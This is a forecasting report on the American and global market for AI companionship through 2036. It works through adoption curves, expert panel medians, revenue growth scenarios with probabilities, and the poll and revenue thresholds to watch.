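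**F = (1 − e^(−(p + q) × t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p + q) × t))**

Across many products, *p* has averaged about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. With those values, adoption is fastest after about six years, and 81% of eventual adopters have the product after ten.

Forecasts for AI companionship depend heavily on when adoption is assumed to have begun. If it began with ChatGPT in late 2022, a typical adoption curve would have reached 11% of eventual adopters by April 2025 and 18% a year later. The share of Americans who had tried AI companionship should then have risen from 16% to about 27%, but YouGov found 14%. If adoption began with Replika in 2017, the curve was already flattening, and the share should have risen only from 16% to 18%, a rise within the polls' margin of error. In that case, only about a quarter of adults would ever try it.

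Two polls aren't enough to tell which reading is right. The Bass model also doesn't account for people quitting, so it is better suited to forecasting first trials than daily use.

### What the expert forecast implies for 2036

The expert panel's median forecasts for daily companionship use among American adults are 10% at the end of 2027, 15% at the end of 2030 and 30% at the end of 2040. If the odds of use grow at a constant rate between the last two dates, 23% of adults would be daily users in late 2036, or about 62 million people at today's population. The odds rise from 0.176 (15 ÷ 85) in 2030 to 0.429 (30 ÷ 70) in 2040, which is 9.3% a year, and reach 0.30 after six years.

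Interpolating along a straight line gives 24%. A single logistic curve through all three medians gives 25% and levels off at about 35%, although no expert necessarily believes in that ceiling. The choice of interpolation method matters much less than the experts' uncertainty. Applying the same method to the typical expert's low and high estimates gives a range of 13% to 36%.

The starting point is also uncertain. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos, which found that 8% of American adults used AI for any purpose on at least six days a week in March 2026. Eight months earlier, AP-NORC's poll had put daily use for companionship at 6%. If both were right, most near-daily users were using AI for company, which is hard to believe. If daily use for companionship was really 4% in 2025 and the odds then grew as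 fast as the experts expect, it would reach about 16% in 2036.

Edelman's figure for near-daily AI use rose to 19% by August. Such a fast rise makes a higher rate of daily AI companionship more plausible, but a rate of 23% would still require more people to seek company from AI every day than now use it nearly every day for any purpose.

Another way to check the 23% figure for daily use is to estimate how many adults would have to try AI companionship. In AP-NORC's poll, 16% had ever used AI for companionship and 6% did so daily, or three daily users for every eight people who had tried it. At that ratio, 61% of adults would have to try it for daily use to reach 23%. In 2026, 14% had tried it and another 14% told YouGov they would consider it. If everyone who would consider it did try it, daily use would reach only about 10% at the same ratio.

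The rest would have to come from young people and from people who change their minds. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and they will be 25 to 32 in 2036, with more money to spend. This is the best evidence for high adoption. But interest in AI was lowest in the United States, Canada and Britain, where only 20% of respondents used it daily for any purpose.

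Some of young people's opinions about AI count against growth. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults were the most likely in Pew's 2026 survey to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. This lowers the forecast a little but doesn't rule out growth, because people do use things they disapprove of, such as social media.

A daily share of about 15% in 2036 seems a better central estimate than 23%, with anything from 6% to 30% plausible. The 15% estimate allows for a lower starting point and the lack of growth in polls so far, but still assumes that use more than doubles.

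### Smartphones, online dating and Facebook

American smartphone ownership rose from 35% in May 2011 to 46% the following February (eWeek, *Smartphones Gain in Popularity, Thanks to iPhone, Android*) and to 68% in 2015 (Digital Trends, *Smartphone usage soars in US as other devices' popularity declines*). Chatbot use has grown at almost exactly the same average rate, from 33% to 49% of adults in two years, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

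| Share of American adults | Period | Change | Yearly growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a smartphone | 2011–2015 | 35% to 68% | 40% |
| Using chatbots | 2024–2026 | 33% to 49% | 40% |
| Ever having used online dating | 2015–2019 | 15% to 30% | 25% |
| Using AI for companionship daily (expert medians) | Mid-2025 to end of 2027 | 6% to 10% | 25% |
| Same | End of 2030 to end of 2040 | 15% to 30% | 9% |

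Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* expects generative AI to grow much faster than smartphones did, because it is generally free and built into other software. That may be right for AI as a whole, but companionship will probably grow more slowly. If daily use of AI for companionship spread as fast from 2025 as smartphones did, three-quarters of American adults would use it every day by the end of 2036, and nothing in the polls suggests that people want this.

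Online dating is a closer comparison because it also met a personal need and carried a stigma. Pew Research Center found that 15% of American adults had ever used it in 2015 and 30% in 2019, though Pew switched from phone interviews to an online panel between the two surveys. The figure was still 30% in 2022. Online dating became ordinary, then stopped spreading while most adults had never tried it. Unlike users of AI companions, people who date online have a reason to stop once they find a partner.

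Facebook shows how strong a daily habit can become. Half of adults used it daily in 2021. FRI, which runs the expert panel, quotes the panelist who compared companions with Facebook as saying that Facebook use peaked at 72% of adults in 2015, a figure from Google's Gemini. If that is roughly right, the daily users in 2021 were equal to about 70% of Facebook's peak audience. In the British survey of AI companionship, only one in eight people who had used it within a year used it daily.

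### Ten years of revenue growth

Users were spending on dedicated apps at a rate of about $1.1 billion a year in August 2026, by Sensor Tower's figures for the two main app stores. Constant growth from there gives three very different markets:

| Yearly growth | Revenue in 2036 | One way to get there | Compared with mobile games in 2025 | Compared with Match Group in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $4.4 billion | 300 million users, 10% of whom pay $150 a year | 5% | 1.3 times |
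| 30% | $15 billion | 500 million users, 15% of whom pay $200 | 19% | 4 times |
| 45% | $45 billion | 1 billion users, 18% of whom pay $250 | 55% | 13 times |

Starting from $1.3 billion, the estimate for 2026 that includes web payments and advertising, would raise each total by about a fifth.

The first row requires only more users, because its revenue of $15 a year per user is close to what Zeta and Chai seem to earn now. The second row requires twice that amount per user from 500 million people, and the third requires three times that amount from a billion. By comparison, 2% to 3% of Character.AI's users paid about $120 a year.

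Spending in mobile apps other than games grew 21% in 2025 to $85.6 billion, according to TweakTown's *Mobile apps made $3.8 billion more than games in 2025*. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* reports that AI apps of every kind took in just over $5 billion that year. Companion apps alone would have to earn nine times that amount to reach $45 billion.

Growth won't really be constant. Companion revenue has more than doubled each year on average since early 2023, and growth usually slows as a market gets bigger. The 2036 total then depends on next year's growth and on how quickly growth fades:

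| Growth in the first year | Each year's growth is four-fifths of the last | Each year's growth is two-thirds of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $37 billion | $11 billion |
| 60% | $11 billion | $5 billion |

An optimist can defend a forecast of $37 billion using only trends that have already lasted three years. The weakness is in the first row, which assumes another doubling in the coming year. That looks unlikely because three of the leading apps can no longer sign up new iPhone users through Apple's store.

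### Four scenarios

The scenarios differ in the 2036 revenue of dedicated products, including web payments and advertising, and in the share of American adults who use AI for companionship daily that year. The probabilities are this report's judgements and assume that no technical change overturns the market. A separate estimate of that possibility appears later.

| Scenario | Revenue of dedicated products | Daily use among US adults | Probability | Plausible range |
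|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest entertainment category | $3 billion to $10 billion | Any level, probably 8% to 18% | 40% | 30% to 50% |
| Companionship inside assistants | Under $3 billion | 8% or more, perhaps up to 35% | 25% | 15% to 35% |
| Large consumer industry | Over $10 billion | Any level, probably 15% to 35% | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Held down by law and stigma | Under $3 billion | Under 8% | 15% | 8% to 25% |

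**A modest entertainment category** would look like today's market, several times larger. People would use companion apps as interactive fiction. The handful of hits would change every few years, East Asia would have strong local products, and film and game companies would license their characters. Revenue would have to grow 9% a year to reach $3 billion and 23% a year to reach $10 billion. The first rate is well below the recent growth of non-game apps, and the second is slightly above it.

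Apps like these earn the most from extras and per-message payments. Companies would therefore tend to favour dramatic characters that profess feelings, end scenes on a cliffhanger and are almost needy enough to drive people away. This scenario gets the highest probability because it requires the fewest changes and Zeta already makes a profit this way.

The second scenario is **companionship inside assistants**, which the absorption thesis predicts. Three or four large companies would have nearly all the users. Dedicated products would keep adult content and a few fan communities, and their revenue would barely double in ten years or fall.

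General AI use is growing quickly enough to make this plausible. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. The main reason not to go above 25% is that people who want a particular character have so far kept paying for one.

This scenario has the most restrained AI, as long as subscriptions and business customers pay for it. The systems tend to be moderately warm, state plainly that they are AI, and sometimes end a conversation. Much of that restraint could disappear if advertising came to pay for most free use.

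In the **large consumer industry** scenario, companion products would earn more than $10 billion from people who consider a monthly payment for a companion as normal as one for music or television. The generation in Gallup's survey would be in its late twenties and early thirties. Forrester reports that a quarter of South Korean teenagers spend an average of 2 hours and 45 minutes a day on Zeta. South Korea therefore already has a mass audience of heavy users, but no country has a mass audience that pays.

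Companies in this market could afford their own models, original characters and lawyers. They would earn the most from persistent memory, characters that claim to have feelings, and gifts that users buy for the characters. Respecting a user's other relationships would earn them the least. Their size would also make them somewhat more cautious, because a company with $5 billion in revenue is an attractive target for lawsuits. Dedicated products have about a 3% chance of reaching $45 billion. The forecasts of more than $400 billion have well under a 1% chance of being right.

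In the last scenario, the market is **held down by law and stigma**. This would require legal restrictions on what adults can buy, large damages awards, or a decision by app stores and card companies to stop dealing with companion products. Age limits alone couldn't do it, since even the high estimate of their cost is 14% of revenue. Users' own reluctance would also reduce demand. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69% of adults said AI would weaken bonds between people. KDAT's *Most Americans Now Use AI Chatbots Weekly, But Prefer Flawed Humans* reports that nine in ten would choose a flawed real person over a perfect AI companion.

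A preference for human company would be less discouraging for the industry than it sounds, because almost nobody has to choose between human friends and AI companions. Most companion users have human friends too, just as many people who prefer live concerts also pay for recorded music.

Legal products in this scenario would be cautious, with frequent reminders, time limits and few claims to have feelings. Unlicensed websites and models that people run at home would offer whatever legal products couldn't, with no one to restrain flattery or sexual content. Lack of interest alone would produce the same two measurements, and the 15% includes that possibility.

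### Which assumption matters most

The 15% growth path makes a convenient base case, with 300 million monthly users, 10% of whom pay $150 a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Low value | High value | Revenue in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who pay | 3% | 20% | $1.4 billion to $9.0 billion |
| Monthly users | 150 million | 600 million | $2.3 billion to $9.0 billion |
| Yearly payment per payer | $100 | $250 | $3.0 billion to $7.5 billion |
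| Yearly advertising revenue per user | None | $5 | $4.5 billion to $6.0 billion |
| Loss from excluding minors | 14% | None | $3.9 billion to $4.5 billion |

The share of users who pay matters most. The low value in that row is close to Character.AI's share in August 2026. No companion company has published a share near the high value, so the high value is a guess.

The number of users and the share who pay may also move in opposite directions. If free assistants took the half of the audience that never pays, the apps would have 150 million users and a paying share of 20%, and revenue would still be $4.5 billion. Absorption reduces revenue substantially only when it takes paying users. A forecast that varies each input independently will therefore overstate the uncertainty in some cases.

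Adoption in the United States has little effect on this revenue. If daily companionship use doubled from 15% to 30% of adults, it would add about 40 million users. In Britain, people use general assistants for companionship about 14 times as often as purpose-built products. If the new American users divided the same way, 2.7 million would use a dedicated app. At $15 a year each, they would add about $40 million, less than 1% of the base case.

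### What could break the trend

Much more capable AI is close to certain by 2036, but its effect on demand for companions is uncertain. Better models haven't brought more people to companionship so far, but some of the panel's forecasters expect future companions to be fundamentally different from today's. One imagined a companion with long-term memory, present in virtual reality or as a hologram, that many people couldn't tell from a human, and thought daily use might approach that of the largest social networks. Very capable AI could also change how much people work, and therefore how much free time they have. This reference puts the chance that better AI moves the market outside the ranges above at about 15%.

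Convincing live voice and video could matter even if models don't get smarter. Many people who would never type to a character might talk to one they could see and hear. Voice and video would cost more to provide, so the first products would probably be expensive or come from companies that can lose money on them. Forrester expects 10% of consumers to try AI glasses in 2026. Devices that are always within earshot would favour whichever company makes their built-in assistant. The chance of a break from this source is about 10%.

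Household robots get about 5%. They alone could change the revenue total, since a million robots at $10,000 each would bring in $10 billion. But most buyers would want one for housework, with conversation as an extra, so counting the sale as companionship revenue would be as doubtful as counting a whole ChatGPT subscription.

These add up to roughly 30%, and a reasonable range is 20% to 45%. A break would be more likely to help assistants than independent apps, because the same advances would improve both and the large companies would have them first.

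| Scenario | If the trend holds (70%) | If it breaks (30%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest entertainment category | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| Companionship inside assistants | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Large consumer industry | 20% | 30% | 23% |
| Held down by law and stigma | 15% | 5% | 12% |

### Indicators and thresholds

Polls are useful here only if they repeat a question. Elon University's 27% and a later Pew figure come from different questions, so comparing them would suggest a collapse that never happened. Even identical questions produce noise. In Pew Research Center's *Mobile phone ownership*, the share of Americans with a cellphone goes from 85% in April 2009 to 80% the next January and back to 85% that September, without a real drop in ownership. A change of two or three points in one companionship poll shouldn't change a ten-year forecast, and the thresholds below allow for that.

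| When | What to check | Threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 7–8, 2026 | Court hearing on the sale of Character.AI | The sale fails and the app closes | Cut 2027 revenue by up to 5%, and leave 2036 alone |
| Early 2027 | Sensor Tower's total for companion apps in 2026 | Below $0.75 billion or above $1.1 billion | Change every revenue figure in proportion |
| Spring 2027 | YouGov's question on ever using AI for companionship, if repeated (14% in 2026) | 20% or more | Raise daily use in 2036 from 15% to about 20% |
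| Same | Same | 10% or less | Lower it to about 10% |
| Mid-2027 | PolyBuzz, Chai and Zeta in Apple's store | None has returned, and web payments haven't replaced the lost income | Move 10 points from the large industry to law and stigma |
| August 2027 | Epoch AI and Ipsos's figure for near-daily AI use (19% in August 2026) | Still below 20% | Treat the panel's 10% for the end of 2027 as very unlikely |
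| First half of 2028 | American adults' spending after California's rules for minors start in July 2027 | Down by more than 10% while other countries grow | Move 5 points from the entertainment scenario to law and stigma |
| January 2028 | The panel's first result for daily companionship (median forecast 10%) | Below 6% on AP-NORC's wording | Lower daily use in 2036 to about 10% |
| Same | Same | Above 12% on AP-NORC's wording | Adopt the panel's 23% |
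| Early 2029 | Dedicated products' revenue for 2028, including web payments | Below $1.5 billion | Move 15 points from the entertainment scenario and the large industry to the other two |
| Same | Same | Above $4 billion | Raise the large industry to 40% |
| January 2031 | The panel's second result (median forecast 15%) | More than 5 points away | Redraw the adoption curve from the three measured values |

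Two events that could happen at any time would matter more than most of these dates. First, a major assistant could offer all adults free characters with sexual content. If dedicated apps then lost a fifth of their paying users within a year, companionship inside assistants would become the leading scenario. Second, an appeals court could rule that an affectionate companion is a defective product for adults as well as children, which would at least double the chance that the law keeps the market small.
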